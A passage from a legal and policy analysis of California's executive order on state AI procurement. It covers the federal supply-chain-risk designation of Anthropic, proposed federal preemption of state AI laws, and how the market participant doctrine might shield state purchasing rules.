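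The two rulings don't formally conflict, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. But they disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and in practice it can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

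### Other federal changes the release could mean

The release refers to "contracting missteps" in the plural, and Newsom's office also accused Washington of dismantling contracting standards generally. Hegseth's memo of 9 January fits the release at least as well as the designation does. The memo applied to every company that sold AI services to the Pentagon, and through it the Pentagon asked those companies to give up their safeguards. The designation came later, as a punishment of Anthropic.

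The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, is another candidate. On 27 February it suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies. In March it proposed a contract clause that would require vendors to license AI for any lawful government purpose, which would extend the Pentagon's demand to civilian purchases. The clause was still a draft when Newsom signed the Order.

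Other agencies followed Trump's directive within days. The Treasury and the State Department ended their use of Anthropic's products, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize Claude. Lin later ruled that eight civilian agencies, including GSA, had acted unlawfully in cutting Anthropic off. So it is unclear from the text whether the release refers to the "lawful use" policy, the treatment of the company that refused it, or both.

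### How clause 2 works

Clause 2 is Newsom's response to federal designations. It assigns the work to the state's Chief Information Security Officer (the state CISO), who is part of CDT.

Under Newsom's order, the CISO must review "any new designations" in which the federal government labels a company a supply chain risk. This covers any kind of company, so a designated maker of routers or drones would also get a review. The order does not require the CISO to hear from the company or to publish the result.

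The CISO then decides whether the designation is "improper", a word that Newsom did not define. It could mean that the designation is illegal, that the evidence for it is weak, or that it was made for political reasons. If it means illegal, the D.C. Circuit's ruling would make it hard for the CISO to find Anthropic's designation under the 2018 act improper, but the CISO could still make that finding about the designation that Lin set aside.

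A security officer might more naturally ask whether the federal concern applies to California. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would interfere with military operations. The CISO could find that fear reasonable and still see no danger in a department using Claude to answer questions about fishing licenses. But the test under the clause is whether the designation is improper, and strictly, this reasoning would show only that it is irrelevant to the state.

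If the CISO finds a designation improper, DGS and CDT must issue joint guidance so that state bodies can "continue to easily procure" its products. The guidance does not require any department to buy from the company, which would still have to win contracts in the usual way and satisfy any new certifications.

The word "easily" suggests that the guidance might simplify purchases. State buyers often rely on work that federal buyers have already done. For instance, the California Multiple Award Schedules, a set of ready-made agreements run by DGS, draw on prices and terms that vendors have negotiated with GSA. If a company lost its GSA contract, a California department could still be free to buy from it but might have to run a slower competition. Guidance could describe another way to buy. Newsom's office probably meant this when it wrote that the Order would let the state separate its procurement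 authorization process from the federal one "if needed".

Even if the CISO decides that a designation is proper, Clause 2 does not require departments to stop buying from the company. To do so, they would have to rely on the state's ordinary security and procurement rules.

The CISO "may also review other federal procurement changes" to see whether they improperly restrict buying, and recommend a response. Both the review and any action on it are optional. GSA's draft clause might qualify for review if it led vendors to change the products or terms they offer states.

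### Whether "new" includes Anthropic

Hegseth designated Anthropic on 3 March, and the Order took effect on 30 March. "Any new designations" would ordinarily mean those made after the Order, so the CISO would have no duty to review the designation that apparently inspired the clause.

The word "new" is better read as excluding existing designations, since Newsom could easily have left it out if he had wanted to cover them. There is some evidence for a broader reading, but not enough to outweigh this. A designation less than a month old is new in the everyday sense, and the governor's office had just complained about "recent" missteps. The guidance is also supposed to ensure that agencies can "continue" to buy, which suggests a company already selling to the state.

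Later events could have given the CISO another opportunity. On 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation under the 2018 act. Someone could argue that this was a new decision, but it only left the existing designation in place. The argument would be much stronger if the full D.C. Circuit struck down the designation and the Pentagon then issued another.

The more promising route is the optional power over "other federal procurement changes". A designation too old for the first sentence of the clause could still count as one of these. The CISO could then review Anthropic's case without reading "new" too broadly. However, the CISO could only recommend measures, and DGS and CDT would have no duty to issue guidance.

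It is unclear whether the CISO has used either power. The clause allows the CISO to keep the work private, and Newsom reported no review in his September order on AI. California kept using Claude, including to build AskCA, which Newsom introduced while the designation under the 2018 act was in force. This suggests that at least one state office saw no obstacle that the CISO needed to remove, though it doesn't show how the office obtained the model.

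### Why a designation does not bind a state buyer

The two statutes give federal officials power over federal purchasing. Section 3252 covers certain Pentagon systems, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that it does not allow the secretary to exclude a company from serving other federal agencies. The 2018 act lets the head of a federal agency exclude a source from that agency's procurements. Neither statute governs what a state buys with its own money. Trump addressed his directive to federal agencies, and Hegseth aimed his wider ban at companies that do business with the military.

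A designation can still affect the state indirectly, and how much depends on the purchase.

Suppose the parks department wants to use Claude to sort public comments and would pay for it entirely from the state budget. The federal designation has no legal force here, so the department could buy Claude with or without a finding from the CISO. Guidance might still reassure a cautious purchasing officer, which would help if everyone were otherwise afraid to sign.

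Departments may have trouble finding a seller even if DGS and CDT tell them they may buy Claude, because the two agencies can't make a contractor sell it. States often buy software through resellers and large IT contractors, some of which also work for the Pentagon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic products entirely. A contractor that did so would no longer offer Claude to the parks department either. One of Anthropic's partners had already switched to a competing model for work on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defense.

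If a health department buys the tool with a federal grant, the general federal grant rules apply. They let a state follow its own procurement procedures for most purposes, but they also ban some suppliers. The main ban, 2 CFR 200.216, forbids recipients to spend grant money on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment and services, including those of the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A Pentagon designation does not add a company to that ban, so the rule would not stop the health department from buying Claude.

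If the ban did cover the supplier, clause 2 would not help, because California accepts the condition when it takes the grant and the CISO cannot release it from the terms of a federal award. If the health department bought from the supplier anyway, the federal agency could refuse to pay for the purchase or demand the money back. The department could instead use state money, since the ban applies to the grant funds. A federal agency could also try to add a condition to future grants that excluded designated AI companies, much as the administration has threatened to withhold funds from states over their AI laws. The validity of that condition would depend on the agency's legal authority, not on the CISO's opinion of the designation.

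The last case is a state system that exchanges data with a federal one, such as a benefits system that checks applicants' incomes against federal records. The federal agency sets security conditions for the connection. If the agency refused to let Claude process its data, the state would have to keep Claude out of that part of the system or lose access to the data, even if the CISO had found the designation improper.

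A civilian agency could not base such a refusal on the designation alone and would need its own legal basis for the condition. The Pentagon, however, has ordered Anthropic's products off all its systems and networks, so California's National Guard would have to keep Claude off any Pentagon network it used. A state university doing research under a Pentagon contract that carried the ban could not use Claude in that research, though it could still use it in its admissions office.

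## What federal preemption would cover, and the exception for state purchasing

California can still buy from a company designated a supply chain risk. Congress could pass a law to prevent this, but the Trump administration has not asked for one. Both the December order and the Framework exempt state purchasing from the preemption they propose.

### One exception in two wordings

Section 8(b) of the December order limited what Trump's advisers could ask Congress to preempt. Their recommendation "shall not propose preempting otherwise lawful State AI laws" on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or "State government procurement and use of AI" (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

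The Framework kept the exception three months later. In part VII, the White House recommends a national standard that would not preempt requirements for "a state's own use of AI, whether through procurement or services they provide". Its examples of such services are law enforcement and public education. So the Order does not contradict the Framework on purchasing, because Newsom was using a power that the administration had twice proposed to leave with the states.

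He could not have assumed that a year earlier. A Senate Commerce Committee memo, apparently about the moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025, warned that the provision would stop states from enforcing rules "governing their own procurement and use of commercially available AI". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) describes that moratorium as covering laws that "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models and systems, and a rule about which AI systems an agency may buy could easily count as a limit.

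The December order and the Framework word the exception differently, which matters if a state wants to ask suppliers about more than the product being sold. The order protects laws "relating to" procurement, which is a broad phrase. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that, in a preemption clause, the phrase would cover any state law with a connection or reference to AI. By the same logic, almost any condition in a California solicitation relates to procurement.

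The Framework protects requirements for a state's *use* of AI, and mentions procurement only as one way a state comes to use it. This wording clearly covers a rule that a chatbot must not store residents' questions, but it is harder to apply to a rule that the chatbot's maker must not sell surveillance tools to anyone, even if both rules appear in the same solicitation. The narrower wording may be an accident, since the Framework is a list of short recommendations and this one may be only a paraphrase of the order. But Congress would have to choose one wording or write its own.

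Both versions also mention states but not cities or counties. This does not affect Newsom's Order, which concerns state agencies, but the exception might not cover a city that copied California's certifications.

### What federal agencies can do without Congress

Section 8(b) restricts only the proposal to Congress. In sections 3 to 7 of the December order, Trump gave federal agencies other work, with no exception for state purchasing:

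- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws.
- Commerce also had to make states with laws on that list ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, and every agency had to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants.
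- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to begin considering a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the Commerce list.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when federal law on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".

A defender of the Order could argue that these sections cover only "State AI laws", and that a governor's instruction to his purchasing staff is not a law. Section 5 supports this somewhat by referring to states "enacting" AI laws, which is what legislatures do. But section 8(b) lists procurement among the subjects of "State AI laws", so the drafters evidently thought purchasing rules could be such laws. They wrote an exception for those rules only in section 8.

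The agencies would still need a legal basis for acting against a purchasing rule. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The commerce argument is hard to use against a state that is buying for itself, because courts usually treat such a state as a market participant. The preemption argument would require a federal regulation that conflicted with the purchasing rule. Because the Order asks officials for recommendations, a court would also probably consider a lawsuit premature until DGS put a certification into a solicitation.

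Commerce was supposed to evaluate "existing" laws, and its list was due 19 days before Newsom signed the Order. A list published on time could not have included the Order, though it could have included California's earlier guidelines on buying generative AI. Commerce could add the Order to a later list, but it would have to explain why a request for recommendations was onerous.

The funding conditions are a more practical threat, because the federal government can use them without proving that a state law is invalid. The broadband condition applies only to "non-deployment funds", which are for purposes other than building networks, and only to states with laws on the Commerce list. For discretionary grants, section 5(b) says an agency may consider any AI law that conflicts with the December order's policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it. A state with such a law could still qualify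 by agreeing not to enforce it while it receives the grant.

For a purchasing rule, complying with the grant condition would mean dropping the certification from solicitations for a few years. California could refuse and lose the grant, or challenge the condition in court. It might also decide that an optional form was not worth losing the grant money, especially if the form had little effect on who won contracts.

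Clause 1 of the Order is largely about disclosure, so an FCC standard could affect it. If the FCC adopted a standard that preempted conflicting state disclosure rules, a supplier might argue that California's form conflicted with it. The supplier would have to show that the FCC had authority over AI models and that a voluntary bid could create a conflict.

The FTC's task is most relevant to clause 1, which concerns harmful bias. The FTC proposed its statement on 1 July 2026. In the December order, Trump complained that states were requiring companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and he might see a certification on harmful bias as another example. But the clause does not dictate any output. A supplier could satisfy it by describing its checks that answers are equally accurate for different groups, and such checks would make the outputs more truthful.

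Colorado is the only state Trump named in his order. He objected that its ban on "algorithmic discrimination" might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Colorado has since replaced that law with SB 189, which Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Bullock also calls the original law controversial, so the state may have had its own reasons for the change.

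The replacement removed the administration's main example of a bad state law, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists another tactic, direct pressure on Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. That tactic gives the administration little leverage over California's Democratic governor.

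### Promises about the product and about the company

Suppose DGS drafts two versions of a certification on bias. In the product version, a supplier attests that it tested the chatbot it is selling to the state and found it equally accurate in English and Spanish. In the company version, the supplier attests that it tests all its models for bias before releasing them to any customer.

The product version fits the exception in both the December order and the Framework because California would be deciding what its own agencies use.

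The company version still relates to procurement, so it fits the order's wording. But a supplier that does not already run such tests would have to change how it develops models for all its customers. The Framework says states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". The White House did not say which principle should take priority when a purchasing condition also affects development.

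California can reasonably answer that AI companies often sell the same underlying model to many customers, and that much of the testing that determines whether a state chatbot is biased takes place before the state asks for bids. To learn about the product, a buyer therefore has to ask about the company's general practices. This argument is weaker for practices that do not affect what the state receives. For example, requiring a supplier to refuse surveillance contracts with other governments would not improve a state chatbot's answers about unemployment benefits.

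The Order lets DGS and CDT ask about either the company as a whole or only the product on sale. Clause 1 suggests the broader version, because it refers to companies' "policies and safeguards" without limiting them to that product. The departments could reduce the risk of preemption by asking only about models the company would supply under the contract. If the company sells the same model to everyone, this narrower promise would still lead to much of the same testing. A form that only asks a company to explain its practices is safer still, because the company can answer truthfully without changing them.

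Another of the Framework's limits could affect clause 1, though the argument for applying it seems weak. The White House does not want states to "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models", and users would commit much of the misuse that clause 1 covers, such as making sexual images of a classmate with an image generator. If the state marked down a developer's bid because its safeguards were weak, the developer might call that a penalty for what its users did. But losing a possible sale is not normally a penalty, and the state would be judging the developer's own safeguards.

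Suspension under clause 3, the contractor responsibility provision, looks more like a penalty, though it would follow a court's finding against the company itself. Clause 3 also covers suppliers outside AI, and the Framework would not preempt laws of general applicability, so the clause could remain in force even if Congress left out the exception for state purchasing.

### Two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have proposed two bills that treat state purchasing very differently. On 4 June 2026, they released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Seven weeks later, they introduced the much shorter FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

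The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) and *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would both restrict the states in exchange for making developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside checks.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What states could not adopt or enforce | A "law or regulation specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | A "law, regulation, order, or other requirement" that puts new substantive obligations on AI developers in three subject areas |
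| Subject areas | All model development | Disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of it, and incident reporting |
| Duration of preemption | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No expiry date |
| Exception for state purchasing | None | Requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments" |

The June draft has no exception for state purchasing, but many purchasing rules would survive under another exception. That exception exempts rules about what happens once a model is on the market, including rules on the "offering, or use" of AI systems. States mostly buy finished products, so a requirement that a chatbot protect residents' data would probably qualify.

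The Future of Privacy Forum warns that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment. A law about how companies offer chatbots to the public would be easier to preserve than one that required companies to change how they train or test chatbots before release. The company version of the bias certification would be harder to preserve because, according to Bullock, the draft's definition of development includes evaluating a model before deployment to decide whether it meets safety thresholds.

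A custom product would raise a stranger problem because the draft treats training and testing a model as development. If a department hired a company to train a model on the state's own benefit rules, the contract would naturally specify how to do both. A court would probably avoid concluding that a state cannot set specifications for a model it is paying someone to build, but an express exception for procurement would have settled the question.

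California could also argue that a contract term is not a "law or regulation." That argument would work better for a clause written by DGS than for a procurement standard enacted by the legislature, such as the one in the vetoed SB 892. Under the June draft, a DGS clause might therefore be safer from preemption than a statute, although it is the weaker legal form.

Bullock doubts that careful drafting would protect states for long. He expects courts to ask whether a state law has the *effect* of regulating development, even if its text addresses something else. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs. California had described the ban as a sales rule, but the Court found that it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law did not allow.

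On Bullock's reading, a state law is vulnerable to preemption if companies can realistically comply only by changing how they develop models. The company version of the certification might fail that test. But a purchasing condition constrains companies less than the ban in *Harris* did, because a company can decline the contract and still sell to everyone else in California.

The **FRONTIER Act** would preempt much less. Bullock had called it a "very reasonable compromise" to replace state rules on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones, and the bill comes close to doing that. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets and says state rules on procurement and use would be preserved. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office,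 still describes the aim as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state regulation.

Most of clause 1 would escape preemption even without the exception. The bill's provisions on disclosure and audits concern catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The kinds of misuse that clause 1 names would rarely reach that scale.

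The exception would matter if California asked suppliers for more. Clause 1 leaves room for other kinds of misuse, so DGS could also ask how a company stops people from using its model to design biological weapons. That question would need the exception because the answer would be a disclosure to a state about catastrophic risk. A term requiring a supplier to tell the state when a safety filter fails would need it too, because the bill's incident-reporting provision covers material failures of safety measures as well as catastrophes.

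The wording of the exception would probably let California ask for both, and use the company version of the bias certification as well. A neighboring exception lets states regulate the people and businesses that use AI, but only if they impose no obligations on developers about training, testing or release. The procurement exception has no such condition. This suggests that a state may set those obligations when it buys, although a court might object if the contract had little to do with the product.

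The preemption clause would not cover some suppliers, because the bill's definition of a developer excludes companies that only deploy someone else's model. A small firm that built a benefits chatbot on a licensed model might therefore have to meet conditions that the bill would bar states from imposing on the model's maker.

The exception might not protect every purchasing requirement. Under the bill, a licensed outside organization would assess the largest developers, and the developers could remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from the published report. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the redacted version. If DGS required every bidder to submit the unredacted report, the requirement would govern procurement, but a developer could argue that it undermined the balance Congress had struck between openness and secrecy. The Supreme Court held in *Geier*, the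 car safety case, that a savings clause does not rule out this kind of implied conflict.

The exception also applies only to the bill's section on state laws. Elsewhere, the bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If California had bought that model, the developer would have to stop supplying it, despite the state's right to make its own purchasing rules. The federal government did something similar without the bill in June 2026, when it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this amounted to ordering the company to withdraw the model from the public.

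### The Senate proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released her own draft in the spring. MultiState calls it the first legislative text for a federal AI framework that Congress could consider. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that she presented it as a way to codify the December order and create "one federal rulebook for AI". The draft covers much more than preemption. The table of contents from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office (2026) includes titles on a national AI research resource, the cost of data centers to electricity customers, and digital copies of people's voices and likenesses.

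A statute codifying the December order would exempt state purchasing if it followed section 8(b). If it enacted the order's general policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework without that subsection, state purchasing rules could be open to challenge.

Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a separate bill in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which summarizes a Reuters report on the talks, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe ones, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text by mid-September. They could copy the FRONTIER Act's procurement exception without giving up much, since a state's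 terms for the chatbots it buys do not interfere with federal decisions about whether a model is safe to release.

### After the midterms

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) had predicted that if Democrats retook the House, legislation would probably be based on the party's own AI framework, not necessarily on Trahan's deal with Obernolte. Trahan proposed floor preemption in November.

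Floor preemption would make a procurement exception less important. If Congress set a floor requiring developers to test their models once a year, California could still demand a test of every new version, as a regulator or as a customer. This would mostly remove the state's main reason for using contracts, which is that Congress might forbid it to regulate.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action as of September. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

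The election does not rule out preemption, because two Democrats, Klobuchar and Trahan, have been willing to negotiate over it. Opposition has also come from both parties. According to Axios, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress on 16 June to remove preemption from the Obernolte–Trahan plan. A bill would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so he could reject a version that left too many state laws in place.

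A sweeping ban on state AI laws is therefore less likely than it was when Newsom signed the Order. But if Congress deadlocks, federal pressure on the states would come mainly from Trump's agencies, and the December order's instructions to them do not exempt state purchasing.

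## When a state acts as a buyer and when as a regulator

If a federal agency challenged one of California's purchasing rules in court, the state would rely mainly on the market participant doctrine. Under this doctrine, a state that acts as an ordinary buyer or seller usually does not count as a regulator. Ropes & Gray suggests that by using its procurement power instead of passing general rules, California may "insulate its requirements from federal preemption challenges". The argument has four steps:

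1. Preemption displaces only state regulation.
2. A state that chooses its own suppliers acts as a buyer, not as a regulator.
3. The Order sets terms only for the state's own purchases.
4. Therefore, ordinary preemption does not reach the Order.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Premise 2 is the hardest to defend, because the Supreme Court has struck down three spending rules that states defended as choices about their own money.

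### Does preemption reach only regulation?

The doctrine began with the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over interstate trade. Courts also use the clause to stop states from favoring local businesses. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Engine Manufacturers Association v. South Coast Air Quality Maintenance District* (2007), the early cases involved governments that showed favoritism in using their own money or goods. In 1976 the Supreme Court let Maryland favor in-state processors in a program that paid for scrapping abandoned cars. In 1980 it let South Dakota sell its cement only to in-state customers during a shortage. In 1983 it upheld a Boston executive order requiring that city residents make up at least half the workforce on city-funded construction.

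These cases would help California answer a claim that the Order burdens interstate commerce, but they don't show that a state buyer can ignore a federal statute. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a state blacklist of labor law violators in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986). Justice Harry Blackmun objected to premise 1 there, writing that the doctrine reflected the concerns of the Commerce Clause, "not any general notion regarding the necessary extent of state power" where Congress has acted.

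Seven years later, Blackmun wrote another unanimous opinion that provides most of the reply, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*. After a lawsuit over pollution, a court had ordered a Massachusetts water agency to clean up the harbor. The agency paid for the construction, owned the sewage plants and chose the contractors. Its project manager negotiated an agreement with the building unions to prevent labor disputes throughout the project, and the agency required every winning bidder to accept it. An association of non-union builders sued, arguing that the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA), the main federal law on unions and collective bargaining, preempted this requirement.

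The Court ruled for the agency. Congress had specifically allowed such agreements in the construction industry, so a private developer could have imposed the same condition. The Court would not infer that Congress had barred a state from managing its own property as a private owner could, unless Congress had indicated this expressly or by implication.

Premise 1 is therefore true as a presumption about what Congress intended. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, adds that the doctrine's scope may vary by statute. It may protect more purchasing rules under an environmental law that leaves most of the responsibility to the states than under the NLRA, which displaces much state labor regulation. Congress has not passed the AI statute, so nobody can say exactly how much the doctrine would protect under it.

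### When choosing suppliers amounts to regulation

In 1980 Wisconsin began listing companies that had violated the NLRA in three separate cases within five years, counting only violations that federal courts had confirmed. State purchasing agents could not buy anything made or sold by a listed company for three years. Wisconsin put Gould Inc., based in Illinois, on the list in 1982 because of four orders against its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them.

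Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its money. The U.S. Supreme Court called this "a distinction without a difference", at least in that case. The state had conceded that it wanted to deter labor violations, and its blacklist worked so automatically that the Court could not credit any other purpose. Congress had put one federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board, in charge of enforcing the NLRA, with remedies that mostly correct violations, and Wisconsin had added a punishment. At least four other states had similar laws, and the Court thought each one reduced the Board's control a little further.

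In *Gould*, the Court acknowledged that a private company could lawfully boycott labor law violators. But it said government "occupies a unique position of power in our society", so its conduct is subject to special limits. *Boston Harbor* later gave much more weight to the comparison with private buyers, but it did not overrule *Gould*. Showing that a private company could lawfully impose the same condition would therefore not be enough for California.

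Massachusetts lost a similar case over foreign policy. In June 1996, it generally barred state bodies from buying from companies that did business in Burma, to protest human rights abuses by the country's military government. Exceptions in the law let some of these companies compete, but with a 10% penalty on their bids, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2006). Three months after the law passed, Congress imposed its own sanctions on Burma.

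The U.S. Supreme Court's *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) held that federal sanctions on Burma preempted Massachusetts' boycott of companies connected to the country, even though both aimed to put pressure on its government. Congress had made some sanctions mandatory and left others to the president's discretion. According to FPRI's *Foreign Affairs Federalism and Well-Meaning Mischief* (2000), the Court stressed several differences between the two laws, including how much flexibility each allowed. A president who wanted to ease the pressure on Burma could not have lifted Massachusetts' boycott. The U.S. Department of Justice's brief, *Natsios v. National Foreign Trade Council*, also objected that the boycott covered companies whose only connection to Burma was through a parent, subsidiary or affiliate.

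Massachusetts had argued that it was only a market participant, like a company that refuses to deal with disreputable vendors. Cultural Survival, an advocacy group, complained that the ruling seemed to ignore this argument, but the Court had already rejected a version of it in *Gould*. Spiro (2000) explained in *U.S. Supreme Court Knocks Down State Burma Law* that the ruling was also narrow. The Court held only that this boycott interfered with a particular federal statute, not that the Constitution forbids every state boycott.

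The third case came from California, which in 2000 barred employers from using state money to "assist, promote, or deter union organizing". In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Brown* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court considered two parts of that law. One applied to recipients of state grants and the other to private employers that received more than $10,000 a year from state programs. These employers had to certify that they would not spend state money on the prohibited activities and keep records proving it. If they mixed state money with their own, the law presumed that part of any spending on union campaigns came from the state. Violators owed three times the amount misspent, and any taxpayer could sue them.

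California said it was neutral and did not want to subsidize either side. But the law exempted some spending that helped unions, such as giving organizers access to the workplace. The justices ruled 7–2 against the state, according to SCOTUSblog's *Chamber of Commerce v. Brown* (2008). They found that Congress wanted employers to be free to argue against unions as long as they did not use threats or bribes. The record-keeping and the risk of lawsuits pressured employers to stay silent or refuse state money, so the law affected much more than the state's own funds.

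In *Brown*, the justices ruled only on grants and program funds, not purchasing, because a lower court had held that the business groups lacked standing to challenge several provisions on state contractors. That makes the case easier for California to distinguish, but only slightly, because the justices relied heavily on *Gould*, which did concern purchasing.

Premise 2 is therefore too broad, because a state that chooses its suppliers is sometimes regulating. The cases suggest how to tell buying from regulating. The Massachusetts water agency got construction without strikes, which its project needed. Wisconsin would have received the same goods from Gould as from a company with a clean record, and the blacklist mainly gave it influence over how companies treated their workers elsewhere.

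### The two-part test

Lower courts needed a more precise way to tell the two kinds of rule apart. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, devised one in 1999 in a case about a Texas city's towing contracts, and the Ninth Circuit later adopted it. A purchasing rule is proprietary, and so usually safe from preemption, if it passes either part:

- **Efficient procurement:** The rule essentially reflects the government's interest in efficiently getting the goods and services it needs, judged by how private buyers typically behave in similar circumstances.
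- **Narrow scope:** The rule is so limited that a court would not infer that its main goal was to promote a general policy instead of solving a specific problem of the government's own.

A rule can pass the efficient procurement part even if it applies statewide. The narrow scope part protects one-off decisions, such as a special condition for a single bridge, even if they are not efficient. Requiring certification from every company that wants to sell AI to California would not be narrow, so the state would have to show that the requirement serves efficient procurement.

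*Engine Manufacturers* is the most useful precedent for California because the government won with a broad rule and an openly political purpose. In 2000 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region adopted rules requiring operators of fleets of 15 or more vehicles to choose cleaner models when they bought or leased street sweepers, buses, garbage trucks or airport shuttles. Some of the rules covered public agencies and others private companies. The federal Clean Air Act bars states from setting emissions standards for new vehicles. California can get a waiver, but had none for these rules.

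In 2004 the Supreme Court held that the rules could be preempted even though they applied to vehicle buyers rather than manufacturers. It sent the case back, and in 2007 the Ninth Circuit upheld the rules for purchases by state and local governments and left a lower court to decide the rest. A requirement to buy a cleaner garbage truck was therefore a purchasing decision when it applied to a city, but might be preempted as regulation when it applied to a private hauler.

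The engine makers argued that the rules had nothing to do with efficient procurement, because the agency wanted to reduce air pollution. The court answered that efficient procurement can serve purposes other than saving money, and there was evidence that FedEx and UPS had both adopted programs to add less-polluting vehicles to their fleets. The engine makers also pointed out that the rules carried fines and criminal penalties, as regulations do. The court did not think that the way a government enforced a purchasing decision turned it into regulation.

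The opinion also suggests that instructing the whole executive branch, instead of setting terms for one contract, does not by itself make Newsom's Order regulatory. The Ninth Circuit cited a 2002 case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld federal rules on labor agreements in publicly funded construction. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that an executive order does not become regulatory just by making the government's practice consistent, as long as it governs only what the government does as a market participant.

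### Applying the test to the certifications

Premise 3, that the Order sets terms only for the state's own purchases, is plainly true of Clauses 4 and 5, which concern the tools that state employees use and the images that state departments publish. Cleary Gottlieb warns that opponents might challenge even these clauses as "onerous" under Trump's December order. Such a challenge could put federal grants at risk, but the clauses would still be instructions to state employees rather than regulation of companies.

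Clause 1 is harder to judge because it allows certifications about either the product or the whole company. A product certification, such as a statement that the supplier tested its benefits chatbot in Spanish, should easily pass the efficient procurement part. A hospital or bank buying a chatbot for its customers would have the same reasons to ask, since it would have to handle complaints about wrong answers.

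California would still need evidence of what private buyers typically do, because the test compares the state's behavior with theirs. The programs at FedEx and UPS provided that evidence in *Engine Manufacturers*, and the engine makers did not claim that private fleets ignored pollution. For AI, the state could collect the questionnaires and contract terms that large companies use with their own suppliers. Ropes & Gray thinks larger companies may adopt California's requirements in their own contracts, which might make this evidence easier to find.

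Requiring a certification about company-wide policies could count as either buying or regulating. If the certification covers the testing of a model that the supplier sells to everyone, California is checking how the supplier made the product, as a restaurant chain might inspect a supplier's kitchen. A court should accept that as efficient procurement.

A promise not to sell facial recognition to any police force would be harder to defend, because it has no bearing on the chatbot. California could point out that private buyers also care about conduct that doesn't affect the goods. Many clothing retailers, for example, refuse to buy from factories that use child labor. The comparison helps California, but in *Gould* the Court struck down a state boycott that private companies could lawfully have joined. A promise about unrelated business would therefore be the riskiest certification under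 clause 1, although a court could strike it down only if it conflicted with a federal law.

The paperwork a state requires can also affect whether a court treats it as a buyer or a regulator. A form that asks a company to describe its safeguards is close to the checks any careful buyer makes. In *Brown*, by contrast, California combined a certification with detailed records, a presumption against employers that mixed their funds, and lawsuits by private citizens. If DGS required a supplier to keep auditable records of every sale to every customer, a court could reasonably conclude that the state was trying to supervise the whole company.

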